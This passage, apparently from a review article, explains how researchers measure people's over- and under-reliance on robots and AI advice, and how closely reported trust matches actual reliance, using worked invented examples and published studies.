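| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 25% |

Hugo and Iris both rely on the robot at a rate that matches its reliability, but Hugo makes no mistakes, while Iris accepts every failure and intervenes only when the robot is right. These are the best and worst possible results for someone who relies on this robot 80 times.

The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. Iris's 20 cases of over-reliance are 100% of the trials in which the robot was wrong, 25% of the trials in which she relied on it, and 20% of all trials. Only the first figure measures how often she relied on the robot when it was wrong.

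Researchers also need both the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate, because a person who stops the robot every time has an over-reliance rate of zero but an under-reliance rate of 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice, of which 13 reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. If a study reports only that over-reliance fell, people may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just have followed less advice.

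Combining the two kinds of correct decision into one percentage causes a similar problem, because if most advice is right, people can raise the percentage just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions about AI advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

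### Why matching the robot's reliability is not optimal

Hugo could tell which trials would fail. Now suppose that nothing distinguishes those trials in advance, and that a person who does the task by hand succeeds 60% of the time. If they always rely on the robot, the task succeeds 80% of the time. If they rely on it in a random 80% of trials, the success rate is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

Each time the person takes over, they replace the robot's 80% chance of success with their own 60% chance, so the best reliance rate is 100%, even though the robot's reliability is 80%. If the person succeeded 90% of the time by hand, the best rate would be zero. If the stakes differ between outcomes, the comparison should use expected points instead of success rates. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about AI systems: if errors follow no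 pattern, people should always go with whichever performs better on average, the person or the AI.

Relying on a system at a rate equal to its reliability is called probability matching. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on automation other than robots, Schuler (2024) notes a debate about whether probability matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty or a limit of human thinking.

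Group averages can resemble probability matching even when no individual is matching. If 80 of 100 people always rely on a robot and the other 20 never do, the average reliance rate is 80%, the same as if everyone relied on it 80% of the time. Schuler describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which just under 10% of participants adopted an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring alarms that were 25% reliable and following alarms that were 75% reliable. In another experiment, most participants treated alarms this way when they could not check them. Researchers therefore need each person's reliance rate as well as the average.

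The two-by-two table can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, and a person relies on it in a random 80% of them. The person relies on it in 16 of its 20 failures, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and steps in on 16 of its 80 successes, an under-reliance rate of 20%. Of the 24 failed tasks, 16 come from relying on the robot when it was wrong. The other 8 come from the 20 trials in which the person stepped in, a failure rate of 40% compared with the robot's 20%. Relying on the robot less would therefore lead to more failures, even though the high over-reliance rate suggests it as the remedy.

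*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in research on AI advice. When people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow too little of its advice. Yet researchers who sort the errors find that most come from accepting wrong advice.

Stepping in can still increase the number of completed trials if the person has some ability to spot failures. Suppose they step in 20 times, and the robot would have failed *k* of those trials. The robot completes 60 + *k* of the remaining trials and the person completes 12 of their 20 by hand, so the total is 72 + *k*. If the person guesses, *k* averages 4 and the total averages 76. They do better than constant reliance only if *k* is more than 8. Even with perfect judgement, *k* is 20 and the total is 92, because the person fails at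 40% of the trials they take over.

With yes-or-no advice, a person who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its advice. The person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy is 58% on average.

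Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people over-rely if they follow advice more often than it is right, and under-rely if they follow it less often. But by their formula, people who can't tell right advice from wrong advice do best by following all of it, which gives 70% accuracy here. The suggested definition would count those people as over-relying even though they got the best result available to them.

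### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a person distinguishes two kinds of event and how readily they respond. A researcher can apply it to reliance by treating the robot's failures as the signals. A hit is stepping in when the robot would have failed, and a false alarm is stepping in when it would have succeeded. The hit rate is therefore 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and the false-alarm rate is the under-reliance rate.

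Sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means that the person steps in equally often whether or not the robot is about to fail. Bias is

*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A positive *c* means that the person is reluctant to step in, and a negative *c* means that they step in readily.

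In the invented example below, Jonas and Kira supervise a robot that is right on 80 of 100 trials. Each of them succeeds 60% of the time when doing the task by hand. The last column shows the best result that someone equally good at spotting the robot's failures could achieve.

| | Jonas | Kira | Best at this sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% | 49% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 47% | 8% |
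| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Bias (*c*) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Tasks completed | 82 | 76 | 83 |

Kira catches more failures than Jonas, but she is no better at recognising them. She steps in so readily that she completes fewer than the 80 tasks she would complete by always relying on the robot. The best strategy lets through 51% of the failures (its over-reliance rate), because catching more would mean interrupting too many successes.

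The ideal bias depends on how common failures are. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formula for tasks where both kinds of error cost the same. The person should respond only when the evidence for a signal is at least

β* = (1 − *p*) / *p*

times as strong as the evidence against it, where *p* is the share of trials with a signal. If 20% of trials are failures, β* is 4. The corresponding value of *c* is the natural logarithm of β* divided by *d′*. For Jonas and Kira, β* has to be adjusted because the two errors cost different amounts. Stepping in gains 0.6 of a success on average if the robot would have failed, and loses 0.4 if it would have succeeded. This makes β* (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 2.7, and the ideal *c* about 0.7.

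Perfect scores need a correction because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. One common method adds half a trial to each count of interventions and one trial to each total. It gives Hugo a *d′* of about 4.5 and Iris a *d′* of about −1.3. The negative value means Iris stepped in more often when the robot was right than when it was wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a different score for the quality of reliance. For a given rate of following advice, it runs from 0 for the worst possible accuracy to 1 for the best. When 70% of the advice is correct, someone who guesses which advice to follow scores 0.5 if they follow half of it but 0.3 if they follow 70%. In contrast, a *d′* of zero indicates guessing no matter how often the person follows advice.

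Many papers on automated aids report a different *d′*, which measures how well the person and the aid together detect targets. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) used it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* to study people's strategies. They compared the performance of people using a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. In one model, people match probabilities, and in others they average the two judgements or defer to whichever is more accurate.

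These comparisons can reveal disuse that a reliance rate would hide, as in two studies of aids that were not robots. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, a later experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's detection, but that people used a 60% reliable aid more efficiently, relative to what it could offer. *Leaving money on the table* found a similar pattern among 127 people, whose performance fell furthest below the best possible when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest.

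### When the person answers first

Correct reliance on advice, like agreement with it, includes cases where the person already had the same answer. To exclude them, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. They count only the trials in which the advice contradicts the person's first answer, and calculate two scores:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of trials in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong and the advice was right.
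- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of trials in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

A perfect score on both is 1. If the person and the AI system start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this counts as over-reliance in the two-by-two table. Schemmer and colleagues leave this case out because nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the advice or on themselves.

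Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI system's advice was wrong for half of them. Explanations of the advice raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR fell from 72% to 69%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that people did not just follow more advice. This is plausible, but the RSR result is also compatible with a fall of about 10 points, as large as the rise in RAIR.

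The two scores can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted good advice more often (a higher RAIR) than people who saw only which features the AI system had used. But they resisted bad advice less often (a lower RSR) than people who saw no explanation.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right, so researchers need to know this as well as RAIR and RSR. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both scores alongside people's accuracy in trials where they initially disagreed with the system. Suppose there are 30 such trials, with the system right in 20 and the person initially right in the other 10. Someone with a RAIR and an RSR of 60% ends up correct in 12 + 6 = 18 trials. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, but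 ends up correct in 20.

### Separating how much from which

Guo and colleagues measure mistakes by how much they lower the expected score. Their rational baseline is the expected score from always choosing the same option, whichever is better on average. Their rational benchmark is the best expected score from choosing case by case with all the available information. The difference between the two is the most a person can gain by using judgement.

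Guo and colleagues then calculate the best possible score for someone who relies as often as the person being studied. The benchmark minus this score is the reliance loss, which comes from relying too much or too little. This score minus the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from relying in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

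For example, a robot arm might carry 75 dry glasses and 25 wet ones. It succeeds with 96% of the dry glasses (72) and 32% of the wet ones (8), or 80 in total. A person succeeds with 60% of either kind. Always leaving the glasses to the arm gives a baseline of 80 successes, while having the person take over all the wet ones gives a benchmark of 72 + 15 = 87.

| | Lars | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Wet glasses taken over | 16 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
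| Dry glasses taken over | 9 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Expected successes | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Best possible at the same reliance rate | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 80% |
| Discrimination loss | 82% | 0% |

Lars and Mia do almost equally well but make different mistakes. Lars already steps in as often as he should, so telling him the arm's overall success rate would not help him. He needs to learn to look for water on the glass. Mia steps in on the right glasses but needs to do so more often.

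Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments on AI advice. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. People did follow the advice too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained very little by adding their judgement to the AI's advice, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

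The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. If a researcher treats each case's outcome as fully predictable, the benchmark is too high, because nobody could have known every outcome in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. With a robot arm, the researcher might group attempts by object, wetness and grip. If the groups are too broad, they leave out warning signs that an attentive person could use.

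Measuring losses in this way suits research on robots, which already had an interest in joint performance. *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration* (Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues, 2007) had included trust in a model of how well a person and a robot perform together.

### A behavioural test for overtrust and undertrust

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed a test for overtrust and undertrust when a person can either let a robot do a task or do it by hand. The test uses the robot's chance of success (*P*auto), the person's own (*P*man), and the person's estimates of both. The person overtrusts the robot if they think it is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse, and undertrusts it if they think it is worse when it is actually better.

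Okamura and Yamada do not ask for the estimates. If the person chooses the robot, the test infers that they think it is better, so:

- choosing the robot when *P*man > *P*auto indicates overtrust;
- choosing to work by hand when *P*man < *P*auto indicates undertrust.

They tried the overtrust half of the test online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was 90% reliable in good weather. After six checkpoints a storm began and its reliability fell to 50%, and an on-screen indicator showed the drop. Participants who examined the pictures themselves were right about 80% of the time before the storm and slightly more often during it. The software flagged overtrust if a participant chose the drone during the storm and had also done so at at least one of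 the previous two checkpoints.

Some participants then saw or heard a warning. Those who received no warning inspected by hand at 15% of checkpoints in good weather and 22% in the storm, a change that was not statistically significant. Among those who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the rate rose from 17% to 63%. A warning at the moment of choice therefore changed behaviour substantially, whereas the continuous display of the drone's reliability had little effect on its own.

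The results for performance are weaker. Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% with no warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The group with the written message did have a significantly higher *d′* (0.92 compared with 0.38), but this measures how well the participant and the drone together found potholes, not how well the participant recognised the drone's errors. The analysis also leaves out the 78 of 194 participants who steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

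The test's advantage over the two-by-two table is that it does not need the outcome of each trial, because it compares a choice with long-run success rates. But it can misclassify other beliefs as overtrust. Someone might know that the drone is right only 50% of the time and wrongly think that they would do even worse by hand. They would choose the drone, and the software would flag overtrust, even though their estimate of the drone is exact. The test also misses errors that don't change the choice. A person who succeeds 60% of the time and thinks that an 80% reliable robot never fails will correctly choose the robot.

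People may also choose the robot to save time. Participants had a time limit, and Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. They suggest multiplying *P*man by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task by hand, but they did not estimate this factor in the experiment.

### From advice to action

These measures were designed for different settings, and some need changes before researchers can use them with a robot that acts.

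| Measure | Original setting | What it needs | What changes with a robot that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over- and under-reliance rates | Automation and AI advice | Whether the system was right in each trial | The outcome is missing if the person steps in |
| Sensitivity and bias | Detecting signals in noise | Whether the system was right in each trial | The same outcomes are missing |
| RAIR and RSR | Advice on a screen | The person's first answer, the advice and the correct answer | There is usually no first answer |
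| Reliance and discrimination loss | Advice on a screen | Both answers, the correct answer and the payoffs | The alternative is the person's own attempt |
| Okamura and Yamada's test | A simulated drone | The person's choice and both success rates | The effort and speed of each option affect the choice |

A person has to act to accept advice on a screen, but many robots carry on unless someone stops them. Someone who looks away or reacts too slowly therefore counts as relying on the robot, so a high over-reliance rate may reflect inattention or a poorly placed stop button. Researchers can check for this by recording where people looked and whether they reached for the controls.

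RAIR and RSR are the hardest measures to transfer to robots because they require a person's own first judgement. Someone watching a robot arm reach for a glass has not first carried the glass themselves. A researcher could ask beforehand whether they would rather do it by hand, but that records a preference, which can't be right or wrong in the way an answer can. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that even with AI advice, many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that asking for one may make people stick to it.

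People can also intervene partway through an action. If a person steadies a glass after the arm has lifted it, they relied on the arm for the lift but not for the rest. Researchers can divide the action into stages such as reaching, gripping, carrying and releasing, and fill in a table for each. Otherwise they need to decide in advance which cell such trials belong in.

### The missing outcome

When a person stops a robot arm, nobody sees whether it would have broken a glass, so the researcher can't tell whether the person intervened correctly or under-relied on the robot. The researcher can count these trials for the bottom row of the two-by-two table but can't divide them between its two cells. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. It doesn't arise when a person rejects an AI system's answer, because the answer remains on record and the researcher can check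 it.

The gap affects both rates. It affects the over-reliance rate because that rate's denominator includes every trial the robot would have failed, even those the person stopped. Suppose a person lets a robot arm complete 70 of 100 actions, of which 63 succeed and 7 fail, and stops the other 30. Both rates depend heavily on how many of those 30 would have failed.

| Failures among the 30 stopped actions | Arm's reliability | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
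|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 100% | 32% |
| 15 | 78% | 32% | 19% |
| 30 | 63% | 19% | 0% |

The arm succeeded in 90% of the actions that the person let it finish, but this is a biased estimate of its reliability. If the person is good at spotting likely failures, the actions they stopped were riskier than the ones they let finish, so the better their judgement, the more the success rate overestimates the arm's reliability.

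A person who does not rely on the robot also does not see how it would have performed, which reinforces the cycle of distrust and disuse that Lee and See describe. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, for example, participants saw the drone's result only when they had chosen the drone.

A separate reliability test can estimate, with little extra work, how many of the stopped actions would have failed. If the arm succeeds 80% of the time when nobody is allowed to interrupt it, it should fail in about 20 of 100 similar actions. Seven of those failures happened during the study, so about 13 of the stopped actions would also have failed. The over-reliance rate is then 7 / 20, or 35%, and the under-reliance rate is 17 / 80, or 21%. This works only if the test uses the same mix of objects and conditions as the study and is long enough to measure the success rate precisely. It also doesn't show which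 of the stopped actions would have failed.

### Scripted failures, simulation and replay

The simplest way to know every outcome is to decide it in advance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the robot arm always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. This made under-reliance easy to count but left no opportunity for over-reliance. To measure both, a researcher can script failures on chosen trials and still know what the robot would have done if the person steps in.

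However, the script determines what the study can show about people's judgement. If failures occur at random and without warning, nobody can predict them, so even the most observant person will have a *d′* close to zero. If every failure follows a visible wobble, the study measures whether people notice wobbles, but real failures may have subtler warning signs or none. Scripted failures therefore work well for comparing how people respond to different failure rates, but they provide weak evidence of how well people would recognise real failures.

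With unscripted robots, a researcher can use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. The software records the positions of the arm and the objects at the moment of the intervention and continues the action from there. The researcher should run the simulation many times because small differences can change the result. If the simulated arm drops the glass in 13 of 20 runs, the trial counts as 0.65 of a correct intervention and 0.35 of a case of under-reliance.

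Simulation is safe and easy to repeat, so it is useful for studying dangerous actions. But slipping and gripping are difficult to simulate accurately, and they may be what prompted the person to step in. The researcher can test the simulator on actions that the person let the robot finish, where the real outcome is known. A close match between simulated and real outcomes is reassuring but not conclusive, because the actions the person stopped may be unusual.

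The researcher can also replay the stopped action on the real robot by putting everything back in place and letting the robot continue without the person. This avoids errors in simulated physics, but the objects will never be in quite the same position, and some failures are too damaging to allow. The robot must also run the same software as before, which matters if it learns from corrections. And if the robot hesitated because the person's hand was in the way, a replay without the person leaves out the cause.

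Another kind of replay uses recordings of complete attempts, including real failures. People watch each one and press a button when they would stop the robot, and the researcher can see from the recording what the robot did next. Everyone can judge the same attempts, so the researcher can compare people's sensitivity directly. But viewers lose nothing if a glass breaks, and they don't have to finish the job themselves after pressing stop. Recordings are therefore better evidence of whether people can recognise a coming failure than of how often they would step in when beside a real robot.

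## How closely do reported trust and reliance agree?

Researchers often ask about trust when they want to know about reliance, because giving people a questionnaire is easier than working out what a robot would have done without their intervention. Others treat reliance as a sign of trust. Either shortcut works only if trust and reliance agree, which they can do in three ways. People who trust a robot more than others do may also rely on it more. Average trust and average reliance may both rise when the robot becomes more reliable. And one person's reliance may rise and fall with that person's trust.

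In the invented example below, three people work with a robot arm before and after an upgrade that makes it more reliable.

| | Trust before (0–100) | Trust after | Reliance before | Reliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Omar | 50 | 70 | 50% | 70% |
| Pia | 70 | 90 | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 50% | 70% |

Average trust and reliance both rise after the upgrade, and so do each person's trust and reliance. But people who trust the arm more rely on it less, both before and after the upgrade, with a correlation of −1 across the three people each time. A manager who used trust scores to predict who relies on the arm most would pick Pia, who relies on it least.

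Average trust and average reliance can also rise together even when no individual's trust and reliance both rise. This would happen if half of a group came to trust the robot arm more and the other half came to rely on it more.

### Do more trusting people rely more?

The broadest evidence comes from a doctoral dissertation on automation in general, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), which collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted average was 0.15, although the dissertation's discussion gives it as 0.13. The 25 correlations it lists average about 0.15 unweighted and about 0.16 when weighted by number of participants, so the weighting makes little difference.

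A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15² = 0.0225). If both measures follow bell curves, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people will also rely more 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes come from small samples. The 0.71 comes from six operators in one of Muir and Moray's experiments and has a 95% confidence interval of −0.24 to 0.97. The −0.23 comes from 18 people. Correlations in larger samples also vary. Among 360 people in experiments by Chien and colleagues, the correlation was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more. Because the results vary, the correlation for a particular robot and task could be well above or below the average of 0.15.

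Some of this variety may come from mixing compliance with reliance on silence. Three papers in Patton's table measured both: those by Davenport and Bustamante, Huegli and colleagues, and Wiczorek and Meyer.

| | People | Trust and compliance | Trust and reliance on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Bustamante | 100 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Huegli and colleagues, smaller sample | 58 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
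| Huegli and colleagues, larger sample | 98 | −0.22 and −0.03 | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 80 | Not significant, no figure given | 0.31 |

In all of these samples, trust correlated more strongly with not intervening when the system was silent than with acting on its alerts. Each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the consistent pattern is more informative than any single figure. The pattern is not a general rule, because other experiments in the table found correlations with compliance of up to 0.45. Patton points out that when researchers omit a correlation because it is not significant, as with Wiczorek and Meyer's missing figure, a review that averages the published figures is likely to overestimate the relationship.

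Reported trust is somewhat more strongly linked to monitoring. People who trusted automation more checked it less, with an average correlation of −0.14. The average was −0.31 without an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which participants had to click to reveal more information. Patton suggests that watching where people look may be the best behavioural measure of trust, which fits Sato and colleagues' finding that people looked less at automation whose performance they trusted. But the −0.31 averages only three correlations, from one study of 35 people and another of six, and would leave about 90% of the variation in monitoring unexplained.

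### What 17 aviators can and cannot rule out

In Ranes and colleagues' flight-simulator study, the 17 military aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation at the start, then completed the Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials. Neither score significantly predicted delegation, compliance or the share of time the automation was on (all *p* > 0.38). Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to how aviators use automation.

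The study is too small to establish this. As a rough guide, a correlation of zero among 17 people has a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to 0.48. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting Patton's average of 0.15. The four trials per aviator add some information about the Jian scores, but each aviator reported their general readiness only once.

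Another difficulty is that the aviators completed the Jian scale after each trial, so they reported their trust after the behaviour that the scores were supposed to predict. A better test would have aviators rate their trust just before a trial and then record what they do.

### Asking about one decision

Reported trust and reliance can agree much more closely when the question concerns a single decision. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. The guide either led them to the exit within about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. Each participant's guide behaved the same way in both mazes.

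In one experiment, participants stood to lose part or all of a $1 bonus if they took longer than 30 seconds. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as if in a real emergency, and they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. After each maze, participants said whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to use it, or that trust had played no part in the decision.

The table shows the second round of the bonus experiment for the 90 people who had used the robot in the first round.

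| | Reported trust | Did not report trust |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot | 44 | 23 |
| Went alone | 4 | 19 |

The phi coefficient (φ) measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the top row and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

Here, what people said about trusting the robot matched their choice for 63 of the 90 people. Of the other 27, 23 used the robot without saying that they trusted it. This gives a φ of (44 × 19 − 23 × 4) / √(67 × 23 × 48 × 42), or 0.42, compared with 0.745 in the emergency experiment.

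Part of this agreement could arise because the table combines people whose guides worked with people whose guides failed. A failure might lower both trust and use, which would create a correlation even if trust made no difference among people with the same kind of guide. But among the 60 people in each experiment whose guide had failed, more trusting people still used the guide more often, with φ of about 0.39 for the bonus and 0.67 for the emergency, calculated from the paper's counts.

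These figures are far above Patton's average, partly because of how Robinette and colleagues asked about trust. They asked about the decision itself, whereas a scale such as Jian's covers general impressions of a system. They also asked after participants had chosen a guide and finished the maze. Some participants may have said they trusted the robot because they had just used it and wanted to make sense of that choice. The high values of φ therefore show that people's accounts of a decision usually fit what they did, but not how well an earlier trust score would have predicted their behavior.

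Studies of other systems also differ on how closely reported trust matches reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues that found a strong relationship, and two that found substantial differences. In one of those two, people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, and the researchers named the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox".

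### Do both rise with reliability?

Trust and reliance can both rise when automation becomes more reliable, even if the two correlate weakly across people. In a dissertation, Patton found six papers that varied the reliability of automation and measured both. Trust and reliance generally rose together, but the papers reported too few figures for Patton to determine by how much.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the later journal version, reports that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, their term for reliance. If an improvement raised average trust by 20 points out of 100, for example, we would expect the share of decisions in which people rely on the automation to rise by about 10 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the ratings would overestimate how much behaviour had changed.

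A ratio like this depends on how researchers put ratings and behaviour on the same scale. For example, the two ways of converting RescueBot's five-point ratings would give ratios that differ by a quarter, too little to explain a factor of two. The ratio also doesn't show which measure changed by the right amount, because the best rate of reliance does not necessarily rise in proportion to reliability.

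The ratio doesn't hold in every experiment either. In Holland and colleagues' colour task, people's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their trust ratings did not. The aviators' use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough.

### Robots that fail

The maze experiments compare use and reported trust after a robot has failed. The table shows how much lower both were in the second round among people whose guide had failed than among people whose guide had worked.

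| | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in use | 13 points | 47 points |
| Difference in reported trust | 40 points | 55 points |

In the emergency, a failure by the robot reduced trust and use by similar amounts. With only a bonus at stake, it reduced trust much more than use, and 70% of people chose the robot again even though only 40% said they trusted it. Robinette and colleagues emphasise the contrast between a 53% fall in trust and a 13% difference in use. This overstates the gap, because the 53% is measured against people's own first round and the 13% against people whose guide had worked. Measured from the first round, trust fell by 53 points and use by 30.

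An earlier failure had no visible effect on people's use of a real robot in a building. In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), 26 people met a guide robot during an ordinary task, and half of them saw it navigate poorly. Minutes later, the researchers set off smoke alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot.

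All 13 participants followed the physical robot. The true rate could still be as low as about 75%, but the result is not compatible with the 50% who used a failed guide in the virtual emergency. The participants and procedures also differed, so the physical robot was not necessarily the reason for the gap. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers should check results from simulated evacuations with real robots, and this difference supports that advice.

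The result measures behaviour, though it is often described as overtrust. Because everyone followed the robot, the behaviour did not vary and could not correlate with trust ratings. It would have looked the same even if half of the participants had strongly distrusted the robot. Errors could still affect behaviour, depending on when they occurred. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where some of the researchers worked, participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

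Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found a similar mismatch in a calmer setting. Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults seemed to make little difference to whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether people could undo its effects. The questionnaire therefore detected a difference that a count of completed requests would largely have missed. Compliance with an odd request is also a weak test of trust in a robot's competence, because a robot that works perfectly can still ask for something unwise.

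Studies of AI advice provide similar evidence. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that reliance does not always fall as much as reported trust. This conclusion depends heavily on an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, the only one of the six studies that introduced errors and then measured reliance.

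### Waiting times and two trust scores

Trust and reliance can also change together for reasons other than reliability. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 online participants to identify emotions in photographs of faces. For each of 40 photographs, a partner first announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant then chose which of them would answer. Participants believed that the partner was an AI system, a robot or a human, although there was no partner. They never saw the partner's answers, so they had no evidence of its accuracy.

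Participants rated their trust during the task and answered the eight MDMT items about reliability and competence afterwards. The averages in the table exclude 11 people who never chose their partner.

| Partner | Chose the partner | Trust during the task (1–7) | MDMT afterwards (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 19% | 3.72 | 3.57 |
| Robot | 28% | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| Human | 22% | 3.66 | 3.31 |

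People chose their partner most often when it was the robot. The robot had the lowest trust rating during the task but the highest MDMT score, so whether trust agrees with reliance depends on the questionnaire. The differences are modest, and excluding people who never chose their partner removes the clearest cases of low reliance. Still, the table shows that a mismatch between trust and reliance can come partly from a mismatch between two measures of trust. The two trust scores correlated at 0.40 among people with the robot partner, but did not correlate significantly among those with the AI system or the human.

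Longer waits lowered trust and reliance by nearly the same amount. The standardised effects were −0.73 for trust and −0.72 for reliance, where −1 would mean a perfect negative relationship if nothing else affected the score. Maehigashi and Yamada then repeated the experiment with 19 students and a real tabletop robot that spoke and tapped a tablet. Two students' data were unusable. Longer waits again lowered both measures, but the effects were smaller, at −0.26 for trust and −0.39 for reliance.

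Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that the robot's physical presence made people differ more in how they responded to it. A simpler possible explanation is group size. They calculated these effects from group averages, with about 15 people per group in the online experiment but only about four in the laboratory. Averaging over more people removes more of the variation between individuals, so the online relationship would look stronger even if individuals had behaved the same way in both experiments.

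In a further analysis, trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of waiting on reliance. This does not establish that people chose the partner less often because they trusted it less. The researchers randomly assigned waiting times but could not randomly assign trust, so waiting could have lowered trust and reliance separately. For example, a long wait gives people a reason to answer a question themselves, whatever they think of the partner's ability.

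### Do trust and reliance move together within one person?

Designers of a robot that adapts to its user need to know whether a change in that person's trust will change what the person does. Correlations across people can't show this, as the example of Nora, Omar and Pia demonstrates. One solution is to measure each person's trust and reliance several times and subtract the person's average for each. Pia's trust scores of 70 and 90 become −10 and +10, and so do her reliance rates of 40% and 60%. The correlation between these deviations is 1 for all three people, although the correlation across people is −1. Two measurements per person are enough for an invented example, but real answers fluctuate, so researchers need many more.

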